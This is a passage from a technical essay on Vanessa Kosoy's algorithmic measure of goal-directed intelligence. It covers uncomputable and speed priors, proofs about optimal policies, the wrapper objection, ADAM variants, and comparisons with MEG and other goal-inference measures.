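Therefore, w is at least 2^(−(d+1)/w₀). With w₀ = 1/1,024 and d = 5, this bound is 2⁻⁶¹⁴⁴, which is extremely small but positive, and it does not shrink as the sequence gets longer.

By Putnam's argument, no computable prior can satisfy such a bound for every computable sequence. With the numbers above, a computable ζ would violate the bound by step 6,145 on the sequence built against ζ.

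So every prior with finite divergence is uncomputable, and K(ζ) is infinite. The short phrase "the optimal policy for U and ζ₀" still picks out a policy (up to ties), but it no longer gives us a program, because no subroutine can compute the probabilities the planner needs. The length of π therefore no longer has a ceiling of K(U) + K(ζ) + 300 bits.

This doesn't yet show that any policy has a high g, because some optimal policies are trivial even under an uncomputable prior. In the discussion under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader constructs a universal machine whose prior gives probability 3/4 to an environment where each button produces its own symbol, and spreads the rest over the usual hypotheses. Suppose the agent wants its history to start with the longest possible unbroken run of the symbol 1, with a utility of 1 − 2⁻ⁿ for a run of n and 1 for an endless run. Pressing button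 1 forever is then optimal, and a program of a few bits can do it. After n successes, pressing another button would probably end the run, so its expected utility is at most 1 − ¾ · 2⁻ⁿ, while staying with button 1 gives at least 1 − ¼ · 2⁻ⁿ.

A goal with a deadline also gives a finite g. If U depends on only the first 20 cycles, a finite table can hold an optimal policy, and a program can implement that table. The same discussion includes this argument for every utility function that depends on a limited number of steps. An infinite g requires a goal that depends on an unlimited number of cycles and on what the prior predicts.

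### Guessing bits from a source that ignores the guesses

In a prediction game, the agent guesses the next bit in each cycle and then sees it. U is the discounted number of correct guesses, scaled so that a perfect record scores 1. If the prior contains only environments that ignore the agent's actions, it is the Solomonoff prior M over sequences of bits.

The best policy is always to guess the bit to which M gives the higher probability. A guess affects only its own cycle, so there is no reason ever to do otherwise. A policy that guesses the less probable bit even once, after any string that M considers possible, has a lower expected utility. No computable policy avoids this, as a diagonal argument shows:

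1. Suppose that a program computes an optimal policy π′. Build a sequence z by writing down, at each step, the opposite of what π′ guesses after the bits so far. (If π′ guesses at random, write down a bit that it guesses with a probability of at most 0.51.)
2. The sequence z is computable, so M learns it. From some step onwards, M gives the next bit of z a probability close to 1.
3. At that step π′ guesses the other bit, or has at least a 49 per cent chance of doing so. It therefore isn't optimal.

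The proof also limits how long π′ can avoid a mistake on z. If its program has 1,000 bits, M's total log loss on z is at most about 1,000 + c bits, as in Putnam's construction. Each step at which the next bit of z isn't the more probable one under M adds at least one bit to this loss, so π′ makes its first mistake within about 1,001 + c steps. But M may give the bits of z up to that point a probability as low as 2^(−1000−c), so the mistake may barely lower expected utility.

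M is not a valid ζ in Kosoy's definition, though. It rules out every environment that reacts to the agent, so its divergence from ζ₀ is infinite.

### When the source may respond

With ζ₀ as the prior, step 3 no longer follows. Let π′ be deterministic. Each of its guesses on the sequence z is wrong. One environment that produces this history shows z regardless of the guesses. Another, the contrarian, always returns the opposite of the agent's guess. The contrarian needs a program of, say, 20 bits, while the program for the environment that shows z has to contain π′ and needs about 1,020 bits. The contrarian therefore starts out about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable. Both environments produce the same history as long as the agent follows π′, so this ratio never changes.

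After a long losing streak, the prior assigns high probability to π′'s next guess being wrong. But it doesn't assign high probability to the opposite guess being right, because that guess would also be wrong in the contrarian environment. Unlike M's predictions, which applied to either guess, what ζ₀ has learned applies only to the guesses the agent actually makes.

Another argument still works. It adapts Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI is uncomputable, and relies on the fact that an agent that expects to lose forever gives up nothing by acting differently.

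Let w be the prior weight of the environment that shows z. That environment assigns probability 1 to every loss, so its weight never falls below w. As in the proof about AIXI, the expected value of continuing with π′ approaches 0 as the losses accumulate.

Suppose the agent switches after t losses and then guesses the bits of z. It will always be right in the environment that shows z, so the value of switching is at least w. Once the value of continuing with π′ has fallen below w, switching is strictly better. The history has positive probability, so π′ was not optimal from the start. The contrarian does not affect the comparison, because it gives no reward either way.

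The argument also applies to a randomized rival. Such a rival can be optimal only if every action it might take is optimal, so it can be replaced with a program that always picks one action whose probability under the rival is confirmed to be positive. The argument then applies to that program.

No computable policy is therefore optimal for guessing bits under ζ₀. An optimal policy does exist, since discounting makes the distant future negligible. With ζ = ζ₀, the divergence is zero and U takes a few dozen bits to describe. No computable policy does as well as the optimal one, so the inequality in Kosoy's definition holds for every g, and the optimal guesser has g = +∞. The proof works for every universal machine.

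Kosoy gives no proof of the general claim that the definition singles out perfectly goal-directed policies because the prior is uncomputable. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists AIXI's score among the "easy to check" properties of the later measure, but it also leaves out the check. Leike and Hutter supply the missing step for AIXI by proving that no computable policy is optimal under the Solomonoff prior when the goal is discounted reward, so no computable policy matches AIXI on that goal. Other goals need to be checked case by case, as the run of 1s shows.

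### How much depends on exact optimality

The results about g = +∞ depend on the requirement that a rival do at least as well as π. Computable policies can come arbitrarily close to π's performance without matching it. If the definition accepted rivals that fell short by up to 0.001, then for any goal with discounting, a finite table would qualify against any policy, and no policy would have an infinite g.

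A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that a very capable computable agent may have a low g, because explicit optimisation algorithms are short. For example, an agent could approximate the Solomonoff prior by running the candidate programs for a limited number of steps, then plan with the result. It could set the limit with the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that even small inputs give numbers too long to write out. If the approximation and the planner take 400 bits and the input to the Ackermann function takes 20, the agent's program is only 420 bits longer than the description of its goal. The agent is itself one of the programs it is compared with, so the goal it plainly pursues can't give it a g above 420, however well it performs. Kosoy agrees that this point is important, and it is why she expects the unbounded measure to be only a toy model and a more realistic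 version to take computation into account.

A rival can do better than such a program by including information that no short program can compute. One example mentioned in the discussion is Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts. Someone who knows its first k bits can run all programs in parallel until the total probability of those that have halted reaches the value given by those bits. Any program of up to k bits that is still running will never halt, because halting would push the total above the constant. This information makes it possible to approximate the prior better, but the k bits count towards the rival's length. A policy that only such rivals can match may therefore have a high but finite g.

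### The wrapper objection

A forum reader objected that the emptiness problem remained. Any deterministic policy can be turned into a reward function that checks whether the agent has so far done exactly what the policy would do. This check adds very little code to the policy, so every policy seems to optimise a reward function of almost exactly its own complexity. The reader asked whether Kosoy meant to separate goal-directed policies from others by this small overhead.

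Kosoy replied that an overhead of about zero is already far too high. Suppose π has 10,000 bits and the wrapper has 40, so the contrived utility function has about 10,040. Since π counts as one of its own rivals and the divergence can't be negative, this utility function supports a g of at most about 10,000 − 10,040 = −40. To support a high g, the utility function must be much shorter than the policy, which means the overhead must be "substantially negative".

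The reader still objected that the wrapper would turn any shorter program for the reward function into a shorter program for the policy. The policy could then never be much more complex than the reward function, so no policy would ever have a high g.

Kosoy answered that this is true of the contrived reward function, but the definition only needs some utility function to work, and for other utility functions the policy can be much more complex. With the wrapped reward function, a program can recover π with a few extra bits by trying each action and checking which one keeps earning reward. In the guessing game, U shows whether a guess was right only after the bit has appeared. Choosing the guess in advance requires the probabilities under ζ₀, which no program can compute.

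Whether the policy is deterministic appeared to matter in earlier work by Orseau and colleagues (2018). According to the summary in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), they put a Solomonoff prior on utility functions and assume that an agent usually takes the best action for its goal and occasionally a random one. They then calculate the probability that an observed system is a goal-directed agent and not "just a device". This kind of prior also penalises wrappers. If the weights of devices also halve with each additional bit, the description of the 10,000-bit policy as an agent with a wrapped goal is 2⁴⁰ times less probable, before any observations, than its description as a device.

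## What is proved and conjectured about the unbounded measure

Since a policy's score g cannot exceed its complexity K(π), Kosoy suggests reading g as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. On this reading, a 10,000-bit policy with a score of 200 consists mostly of detail that serves no simple goal.

Some computable policies score close to this limit. One example uses the guessing game under the Solomonoff prior ζ₀, where no computable policy is optimal, with a goal that takes 50 bits. Only finitely many programs are shorter than n bits, and the best policy among them falls short of the optimum by some margin, so some longer program does better. Let πₙ be the policy with the shortest program that beats every policy with a program shorter than n bits. Then K(πₙ) is at least n. Any policy that does at least as well as πₙ also beats all those policies,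 so its program cannot be shorter than that of πₙ. The score of πₙ is therefore at least K(πₙ) − 50.

No program can produce πₙ from n for every n, because such a program, together with a description of n, would be a program for πₙ much shorter than n bits. In general, a program that outputs a policy with a score of 10,000 must be about 10,000 bits long.

### Changing the universal machine

Changing the universal machine can reverse the ranking of two agents on Legg and Hutter's measure Υ. Kosoy prefers g partly because, she says, changing the machine shifts it by at most a constant. The closest equivalent for Υ is that changing the machine multiplies each score by a factor between 2^(−c) and 2^c. This bound is informative only for scores very close to 0, a case *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls "pretty meaningless".

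In the definition of g, changing the universal machine shifts the complexities K(π′) and K(U) by at most a constant, but the divergence D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) is less stable. Suppose ζ₀ gives some event a probability of 1/1,024 and ζ gives it 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The event adds about 1 bit to the divergence. If a new machine raises the probability under ζ₀ to 1/2, the event adds about 500 bits. Another choice of U and ζ might offset this increase, but Kosoy doesn't prove that one always exists, so her claim still needs a proof for finite scores.

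The claim is easy to prove for infinite scores. Whether some computable policy does as well as π for a given U and ζ doesn't depend on the universal machine. Changing the machine multiplies the Solomonoff prior by at most a fixed constant, so a finite divergence stays finite. A policy with an infinite score on one universal machine therefore has an infinite score on all of them.

An infinite score does not guarantee sensible behaviour. AIXI with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior has infinite g because it is uncomputable and optimal for that prior, and the prior's divergence from ζ₀ is finite. Yet it may press the left button forever because it expects a disaster if it presses the right one. Υ scores every policy under one prior, so the scores depend on the reference machine. Kosoy's measure avoids this dependence by scoring each policy under a prior chosen to suit it.

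Even if changing the machine shifts every score by at most a constant, the constant matters for policies of modest complexity. If it is 500 bits, policies that score 5,000 and 3,000 keep their order, but policies that score 600 and 200 may swap. For any single computable policy, one can also build a machine that runs it on a one-bit program, so its score on that machine is at most 1.

### The 2023 version

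*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* replaces the original definition with the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM). Kosoy calls the definition tentative. For a universal machine M, let ζ_M be the Solomonoff prior that M defines. Then

g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where the minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π at maximising U under ζ_M. The supremum (sup) is the largest value, or the limit if no single choice attains it. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that describes both the utility function and the machine. A fixed reference machine M₀ defines all the complexities. If U and M together take 80 bits and the shortest rival takes 9,000, the policy scores at least 8,920.

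Changing M₀ shifts K(π′) and K(U, M) by at most some c each. ADAM no longer contains the divergence, so the score shifts by at most 2c.

Kosoy lists four properties of the measure: AIXI has an infinite score; a computable policy π scores at most about its own complexity, K(π); some computable policies have arbitrarily high scores close to this bound; and the choice of reference machine matters only up to a constant.

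She also considers two variants that replace the shortest rival with a random one. Let ξ now be a Solomonoff prior over policies, and let p be the probability that a policy drawn from ξ does at least as well as π. The variants are

g′(π) = sup over U and M of [ log₂(1/p) − K(U, M) ],

g″(π) = log₂ of the average of 1/p over U and M,

where the average uses a Solomonoff prior over pairs of utility functions and machines. Up to a constant, g′ is the smallest of the three. A rival with a program of k bits has a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ or more under ξ, so log₂(1/p) cannot be much more than the length of the shortest rival. And g″ is at least about g′ because the average includes every pair with a weight of about 2^(−K(U, M)) or more. Kosoy asks whether all three agree up to a constant. She slightly prefers g, because she does not know whether g′ and g″ can come close to a policy's complexity.

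### Can chance produce a high score?

A short program can output a complex policy only if it has access to coin tosses. Most strings of 10,000 coin tosses have a complexity of about 10,000 bits, so a policy that presses buttons according to such a string could have a score of up to about 10,000. Kosoy expects most such policies to have low scores. She conjectures that if a program ϖ turns coin tosses into policies, their average score is at most about K(ϖ). She had earlier suggested that one could prove the weaker claim that, for any such program, the probability of a score above g approaches zero as g grows.

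A counterexample to both claims follows from her definitions, although it does not appear in her posts. An agent has two buttons and presses them according to an infinite sequence of coin tosses, fixed in advance. The goal is to avoid patterns in the presses. After t cycles, the reward function runs all programs for t steps. The reward is 1 in every cycle until, for some m, a program shorter than m − 10 bits has printed the agent's first m presses. From then on, the reward is 0. A short program computes this reward.

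1. By Kraft's inequality, the probability that endless coin tosses ever contain such a pattern is at most 2⁻¹⁰. With a probability of at least 1,023/1,024, the agent therefore earns the maximum forever, whatever it observes.
2. A computable policy without randomness eventually produces a pattern that the search finds. A policy that tosses its own coins has a small but positive probability of producing one. Neither kind attains the maximum expected utility.
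3. No computable policy does as well as the agent, so its score is infinite.

The argument assumes that the interaction never ends, as in Kosoy's original definition, where every environment always returns another observation. ADAM uses priors that leak probability, so the interaction can end. If an agent forfeits the remaining reward when that happens, a rival might gain more by surviving longer than it loses when the search finds its pattern. The argument does not settle that case.

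The variant g′ gives this agent a low score for this goal, because a policy drawn from ξ also has a reasonable chance of tossing coins, and coin tossing almost always succeeds. So on this reading of the definitions, g and g′ differ by more than a constant.

Kosoy's conjecture can be proved for g′. For any fixed U and M, the probability that a policy drawn from ξ ranks in the top fraction t of ξ is at most t. By dominance, ϖ produces a policy of that rank with probability at most about 2^(K(ϖ)) · t. To score s or more for this U and M, a policy must be in the top fraction 2^(−s−K(U, M)). Summing over all pairs (U, M) and applying Kraft's inequality shows that ϖ produces a policy with a g′ of s or more with probability at most about 2^(K(ϖ)−s). If ϖ takes 100 bits, including the constants, the chance of a score of 120 or more is at most one in a million. This is a reason to prefer g′, although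 Kosoy slightly prefers g.

### How the scores are spread

Kosoy also asks how densely the possible scores fill the scale. She wants a function f, growing as slowly as possible, such that for every n some policy scores between n and f(n).

For g, random strings again limit the gaps on the scale if interactions never end. Suppose a policy presses the n bits of an incompressible string and then one button forever, and the search for patterns applies only to the first n presses. A rival that earns the maximum must also produce an incompressible string, so it needs close to n bits, and the policy itself needs little more than n. The policy's score therefore differs from n by at most a multiple of log n, and gaps on the scale are no larger than that. But these policies are meaningless strings, so the result gives little information about how degrees of intelligence are spread.

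A similar problem concerns finite-state policies, which have n internal states and a table giving the next state and action for each state and observation. With 1,000 states, two observations and two actions, the table has 2,000 entries of about 11 bits each, so the policy's complexity and score are at most about 22,000 bits plus a constant. In general, this upper bound grows like n log n. Kosoy asks how close scores can come to the bound, and in particular whether they can grow in proportion to n. The policy that presses an incompressible string needs only one state per bit, so under the same assumption its score does grow in proportion to n. Whether scores can grow faster than that, up to n log n, remains open.

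### Whether a high score determines the goal

A policy can score highly for more than one goal. Kosoy originally conjectured that if the score is high enough, any two explanations of the same policy would agree in practice. If a policy scores at least g for the goal and prior (U, ζ) and also for another pair, then the best policy for the other pair should come within ε of the best possible result for U under ζ. A reader objected that this does not identify U. Kosoy replied that the aim is to find behaviour that achieves the unknown goal, not necessarily to name it. She added that her formal statement was probably false, though another version might work.

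*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* states a more precise conjecture for the case where the prior is known. If two computable utility functions, U₁ and U₂, have the same optimal policy, then near every history, U₂ is U₁ multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. A transformation such as squaring can change decisions. A guaranteed utility of 0.6 beats a coin toss between 0 and 1, which is worth 0.5 on average, but after squaring, the guaranteed option is worth 0.36 and the coin toss is still worth 0.5.

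Kosoy now marks this conjecture as false. A reader asked what happens if a strange position in the game of Go, which the best player never reaches, has a utility of −1.01 instead of −1. She agreed that such changes refute the statement: one can set the utility to 0 after any action that the optimal policy never takes, and the policy remains optimal. She suggested four repairs:

- Let utility depend only on observations. An action that the policy never takes then no longer identifies a history whose utility can change freely.
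- Use what she calls instrumental reward functions, a narrower class of rewards.
- Compare U₁ and U₂ only on histories that the policy can produce. She warns that this may tell an imitator too little.
- Require the policy to be optimal even after mistakes it would never make. It is unclear how to extend this to finite scores.

The same reader found a counterexample that also applies to the repair based on observations. The goal is to start with the longest possible run of 1s. For a run of length n, let U₁ be 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and U₂ be 1 − 3⁻ⁿ. On a suitable universal machine, pressing button 1 forever is optimal for both. If U₁ were αU₂ + β near the endless run, α would have to equal (3/2)ⁿ for every large n, which is impossible. However, this policy has a very low score, and the conjecture is meant for policies with infinite scores. The reader suspects that the conjecture fails for those too, but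 has no concrete example. In the correction, Kosoy says only that other versions might be true.

If the prior is also unknown, an observer can at best recover the product of probability and utility. A person who carries an umbrella may think rain has a 20 per cent probability and count getting wet as a loss of 10, or think it has a 40 per cent probability and count getting wet as a loss of 5. The expected loss is 2 in both cases.

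### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Kosoy accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's premise that every policy is optimal for some contrived goal, but not their conclusion that behaviour alone can hardly ever justify ascribing one. Her reply relies on assumptions that don't come from the behaviour. She counts complexity against a goal, and she treats a policy as evidence for a goal only if shorter programs cannot do as well. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* notes more generally that any algorithm for learning rewards must assume how they relate to the data. For example, an algorithm might assume that the observed agent discounts the future exponentially. If the agent instead discounts hyperbolically, so that its preferences can change as a reward gets closer, the algorithm may infer the wrong reward.

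Proving a repaired conjecture would show that Kosoy's assumptions are enough to recover a goal in the limit of very high scores. It would not refute Armstrong and Mindermann for someone who rejects those assumptions. It would also reveal little about policies of modest complexity, whose inferred goal may change with the universal machine. Kosoy accepts this for the simplest cases, saying there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock.

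People are much more complex than rocks, but computing g requires a person's complete policy, and an observer sees only a small part of what a person would do in all possible circumstances. Kosoy's intended use, building an imitator that pursues an observed agent's goals significantly better than the agent does, raises another difficulty. If the agent's score is infinite, its goal may be easiest to infer, but the agent is already optimal, so the imitator can't do better. If the score is finite, errors in the inferred goal may cancel out the improvement. Kosoy suggests giving the imitator more observations, more actions or faster hardware than the agent has.

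### Other measures of goal-directedness

In "Agents and Devices", Orseau and colleagues allow for an agent's occasional random actions. Kosoy's definition does not model errors, and a clumsy policy is just one that more policies match or outperform.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is based on how well a goal predicts behaviour. For each level of success at the goal, MEG takes the most random policy that achieves that level. It then finds which of these policies best predicts the observed actions and subtracts the accuracy of a uniformly random guess from that policy's accuracy.

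In its main example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives each move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8, for an average log probability of −0.50 in natural logarithms. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. A mouse that always moves away from it has the same MEG, because a policy that always fails at a goal is just as predictable. Multiplying the utility function by any number other than zero does not change MEG. If the actions cannot affect the goal, MEG is zero.

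Both of these perfectly predictable mice would score near zero on Kosoy's measure, because a very short program performs just as well. MEG measures whether behaviour fits a goal, while g also depends on whether it is hard to do as well by other means. A thermostat that always switches on the heating at the right time could have the maximum MEG for its task and almost no g.

MEG has no term for the complexity of the goal. When the goal is unknown, MEG uses the best prediction from a chosen class of utility functions. If the class includes a utility function that rewards only the observed policy, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. Whoever chooses the class therefore has to exclude contrived goals, which Kosoy's definition handles with the K(U) term. However, MEG does not depend on a universal machine, and published algorithms compute it for finite decision problems.

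Both measures use only behaviour and a model of the environment. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* also mentions work by Biehl and Virgo on whether a system's internal states can be interpreted as beliefs about the hidden state of its environment. Such a test can distinguish two machines with the same policy, which neither g nor MEG can do.

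## Priors that charge hypotheses for computation

The Solomonoff prior does not depend on how long its programs run. A prior can instead give less weight to programs that run longer, and this can make it computable. Kosoy's first definition of goal-directed intelligence used such a prior.

### Adding the logarithm of the running time

The simplest charge is Levin's complexity Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

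Kt(x) = min over p of [ ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x) ],

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x.

Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so both are measured in bits. Suppose a program needs a particular n-bit string and has a quick test for recognising it. The program can contain the string, which adds n bits to its length, or it can try all 2ⁿ candidates, which adds about n to the logarithm of its running time. Both methods add about n bits under Kt, but the search adds almost nothing under K, which counts only length.

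| Program | Length | Steps | Weight 2^(−length) | Weight with time charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 bits | 2⁴⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹⁴⁰ |
| B | 120 bits | 2¹⁰ | 2⁻¹²⁰ | 2⁻¹³⁰ |

A is about a million times as probable as B when only length counts, but the charge for time makes B about a thousand times as probable as A. The charge is still mild. A computer running at a billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed about 2⁸⁸ steps, which add only 88 bits.

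Unlike K, Kt is computable. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes an algorithm called FAST that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, each program p of at most i bits runs for 2^(i−ℓ(p)) steps, where ℓ(p) is its length. A program prints x in phase i exactly if its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most i, so the first phase in which x appears gives Kt(x), rounded up. The algorithm doesn't have to wait for shorter programs that are still running, because their length plus the logarithm of their running time already exceeds i. The search can still take many steps. Program A, for example, first succeeds in phase 140, which takes about 2¹⁴⁷ steps.

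### The speed prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, published in 2002, uses these phases to assign probabilities. A program adds 2^(−i) · 2^(−ℓ(p)) to the probability of x for every phase i in which it prints x. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, the total is

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t(p, x), summed over all minimal programs p for x.

The length counts twice because it affects both the program's weight within a phase and the first phase in which it succeeds. They propose a variant that counts it once:

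S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x).

Program A contributes about 2⁻²⁴⁰ to the first sum and 2⁻¹⁴⁰ to the second.

Both priors have two properties that the Solomonoff prior lacks. First, the strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most about 1/t, so strings that need more than 2⁴⁰ steps share at most about one part in a trillion. Second, if some program prints the first n bits of a sequence in f(n) steps, programs slower by an ever-growing factor contribute a negligible share of those bits' probability once n is large.

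The dominance argument still works, but the guaranteed fraction now shrinks as the running time grows. Since S_Kt(x) is at least as large as any single term in its sum, its log loss on x is at most ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x) for any program p that prints x. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps. After a million bits, the loss is at most about 140 bits for S_Kt and about 240 bits plus a constant for S_Fast, compared with 100 bits for the Solomonoff prior. For any sequence that a program can print in polynomial time, the number of errors under either speed prior therefore grows at most in proportion to log n.

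Random sources are harder to predict, and Filan and colleagues consider those whose probabilities an algorithm can estimate, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time. A predictor based on S_Kt makes more errors than one that knows the source, but the expected excess after n predictions grows no faster than √(n log n), so the excess per prediction tends to zero. Their proof does not work for S_Fast. A program that reproduces n fair coin tosses by copying them from its input has a length of about n bits, and S_Fast counts that length twice. The proof therefore guarantees the tosses a probability of only around 2^(−2n), while their true probability is 2⁻ⁿ. Filan and colleagues suspect that the error bound does not hold for S_Fast, but they leave the question open.

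The prior with the better guarantee takes longer to compute:

| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Approximating the probability of any string of n bits | exponential time | doubly exponential time |
| The same in polynomial time for every string | impossible | impossible |
| Along a sequence that a program prints in polynomial time | polynomial time | exponential time |

After k phases of FAST, the contributions still missing from S_Fast add up to at most 2^(−k). Since S_Fast gives every string of n bits a probability of roughly 2^(−2n) or more, a little over 2n phases are enough. The contributions missing from S_Kt shrink much more slowly. A program takes at least one step to read each of its bits but may take few more, so programs longer than k bits can still contribute up to 1/(k + 1). S_Kt therefore requires on the order of 2ⁿ phases. For a string of only 20 bits, that is about a million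 phases, the last of which takes more than 2^(1,000,000) steps.

### Sequences that the speed priors learn slowly or never

The limit ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x) depends on how fast the running time grows. If the 100-bit program needs 2^√n steps to print n bits, the limit for S_Kt after a million bits is 1,100 bits, still a small fraction of the million. If it needs 2ⁿ steps, the limit is 100 + n, which is no better than guessing by coin toss. Filan and colleagues point out that any such argument requires growth slower than exponential. The uniform measure already gives every n-bit string at least 2⁻ⁿ times the probability that any other measure gives it, even though its predictions never improve with data.

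Putnam's construction proves that a prior fails, which a weak limit on its loss does not. An algorithm can approximate S_Fast in exponential time, so another can build a sequence that contradicts S_Fast's predictions, also in exponential time. S_Fast loses about one bit at every step of that sequence, while the Solomonoff prior learns it with a total loss no greater than the length of the program that generates it. The corresponding sequence for S_Kt takes doubly exponential time to build. The speed priors easily learn Putnam's own example, the law about prime-numbered positions, because testing small numbers for primality is quick.

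### Kosoy's five costs

Kosoy's bounded definition penalizes more than running time. She represents a policy or environment as a finite automaton, which has finitely many internal states. In each cycle, the automaton receives a symbol, changes state and outputs a symbol, possibly at random. A program outputs the circuit of logic gates that carries out each cycle. For a goal, the program outputs an automaton that tracks the history, a reward for each of the automaton's states, and a discount factor.

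| Cost | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Description | length of the program |
| Computation time | number of gates in the circuit |
| Computation space | depth of the circuit, or bits needed to store the state, whichever is larger |
| Precomputation time | steps the program takes to output the circuit |
| Precomputation space | memory the program needs for this |

Kosoy compares precomputation to training a policy and computation to using it once trained.

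The complexity C is a weighted sum of the five quantities, with the logarithms of the two times used for the same reason as in Kt. She calls the weights prices and suggests fixing the weight of description at 1. Any of the others may be zero. Suppose a 300-bit program takes 2³⁰ steps to output a circuit of 2²⁰ gates. If both times have a weight of 1 and space has a weight of 0, C is 300 + 30 + 20 = 350. If the weight of both times rises to 3, C is 300 + 90 + 60 = 450.

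The prior ζ₀ gives each program that outputs a valid environment a weight proportional to 2^(−C). This prior is computable if the penalty c on precomputation time is positive. Before normalisation, the programs still running after T steps have a combined weight of at most T^(−c), so one can stop after T steps and bound the error.

The definition of g keeps its form, with C in place of K. Every policy π′ that does at least as well as π must now satisfy

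C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g.

With K and a computable prior, no policy could score more than about the length of a general planner, which was 300 bits in the earlier example. C also counts the computation a policy uses when it runs the planner's search. Suppose the goal is to solve a puzzle by pressing two buttons 1,000 times in the right order. A small circuit can check a solution, but the only way to find one is to try up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences. This search adds about 1,000 to the C of a planning policy. A policy that reads the presses from a table avoids the search, but the table takes 1,000 bits. If the C of the goal and prior totals 250, g is about 750. Kosoy explains this by noting that solving a problem can take much more computation than evaluating the goal or sampling from the prior, even when everything involved is computable.

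The result depends on which computation is penalized. If precomputation carried no penalty, a 550-bit program containing the goal, the prior and the planner could search in advance and output a circuit with the solution built in. A circuit of a few thousand gates would add only about 12 bits at a penalty weight of 1, and g would fall to little more than 300.

### Raising the prices

Kosoy claims that raising the penalties on computation can lower a policy's g by at most a constant. Informally, an agent that is very intelligent under light penalties should still be very intelligent under heavy ones. She gives no proof, and a proof would have to account for the goal's own penalty, C(U), which also rises. Suppose that evaluating the goal takes a circuit of 2³⁰ gates, while the rival with the lowest penalty reads its actions from a table with a circuit of 2¹⁰ gates. Raising the penalty rate for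 computation time from 1 to 2 adds 30 to C(U) and only 10 to the rival's penalty, so g for this goal falls by 20. With a larger circuit for the goal, the policy's g would fall further unless some other goal made up the difference.

She also thinks that a policy with infinite g still has infinite g when the penalties for computation rise, and this claim is easier to support. For a given U and ζ, the penalties do not affect whether some finite automaton does as well as the policy. Raising them increases an environment's weight by at most a fixed factor, because the prior is normalised, so a finite divergence should stay finite. She concludes that a policy that is perfectly goal-directed in the unbounded sense is also perfectly goal-directed under any penalties. This conclusion also requires that a finite automaton can evaluate the policy's goal.

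If only one resource has a price, the lowest price at which a policy is perfectly goal-directed could itself measure intelligence, with a lower value meaning more intelligence. This measure covers fewer policies than g does, because it does not apply to policies that a finite automaton can match at every price. Kosoy compares the prior to the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which gives higher-energy states exponentially less probability. The prices correspond to thermodynamic parameters such as temperature, and she speculates that the lowest price might mark a phase transition.

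### A bounded mixture falls outside its own class

Putnam's argument still applies when "computable" is replaced with "computable within a time limit". Suppose a mixture covers every sequence whose first n bits some program can print within T(n) steps. If a program could also compute the mixture's predictions and print the opposite bits within T(n) steps, the mixture would have to learn a sequence that contradicts every one of its predictions, which is impossible. The mixture therefore takes longer to compute than the hypotheses it covers. The usual way of computing it runs every program, so with 2²⁰ programs and 1,000 steps per program for each bit, a single prediction takes about a billion steps.

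Filan and colleagues use the same argument to prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either speed prior, because both priors learn every sequence that a program can print in polynomial time.

In 1989, Vladimir Vovk had instead fixed a single polynomial limit on each hypothesis's running time and a logarithmic limit on how many bits of its program may be read. He proved that a polynomial-time predictor succeeds on every source within those limits. The predictor avoids the contradiction because its own running time may be a larger polynomial. Filan and colleagues object that someone must choose the limits in advance, and that the predictor fails on some sources that need only a slightly larger polynomial. S_Kt requires no such choice but takes far more time.

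The problem is worse when agents with the same design meet. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that an agent with limited resources usually needs hypotheses that take little computation to simulate. Simulating another agent of the same design takes more computation than simulating any of those hypotheses, so the agent's prior does not include the other agent. If the two agents did try to simulate each other, they would enter an infinite loop.

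Sampling from a bounded mixture is much easier than predicting with it. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty et al., 2026) proves that for any time limit p, there is a distribution that dominates every process a program can sample within p, and that this distribution can itself be sampled in time polynomial in p. For a process with a 100-bit program, the distribution's excess log loss is at most about 113 bits plus a constant. A sampler only needs to pick a random program and run it on coin tosses, whereas a predictor has to work out which programs fit the data it has seen. Drawing samples until one matches the data might take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts for 100 bits of irregular data.

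### One-way functions and the difficulty of prediction

Whether a faster method of prediction exists depends on an unsolved problem in cryptography. A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given f(s) for a random s, no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomized one, has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since nobody knows how to recover the factors in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. Private-key encryption and digital signatures require one-way functions, but nobody has proved that any exist.

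A simple source shows why one-way functions would make bounded prediction hard. Let f be a one-way function that never maps two inputs to the same output. In each round, the source picks a random s, prints f(s) and then prints s. If the source has a fast program of 100 bits, a mixture that gives this program the weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ loses at most 100 bits more in total than the source's own probabilities, however many rounds there are. After enough rounds, the mixture therefore predicts s from f(s) almost perfectly.

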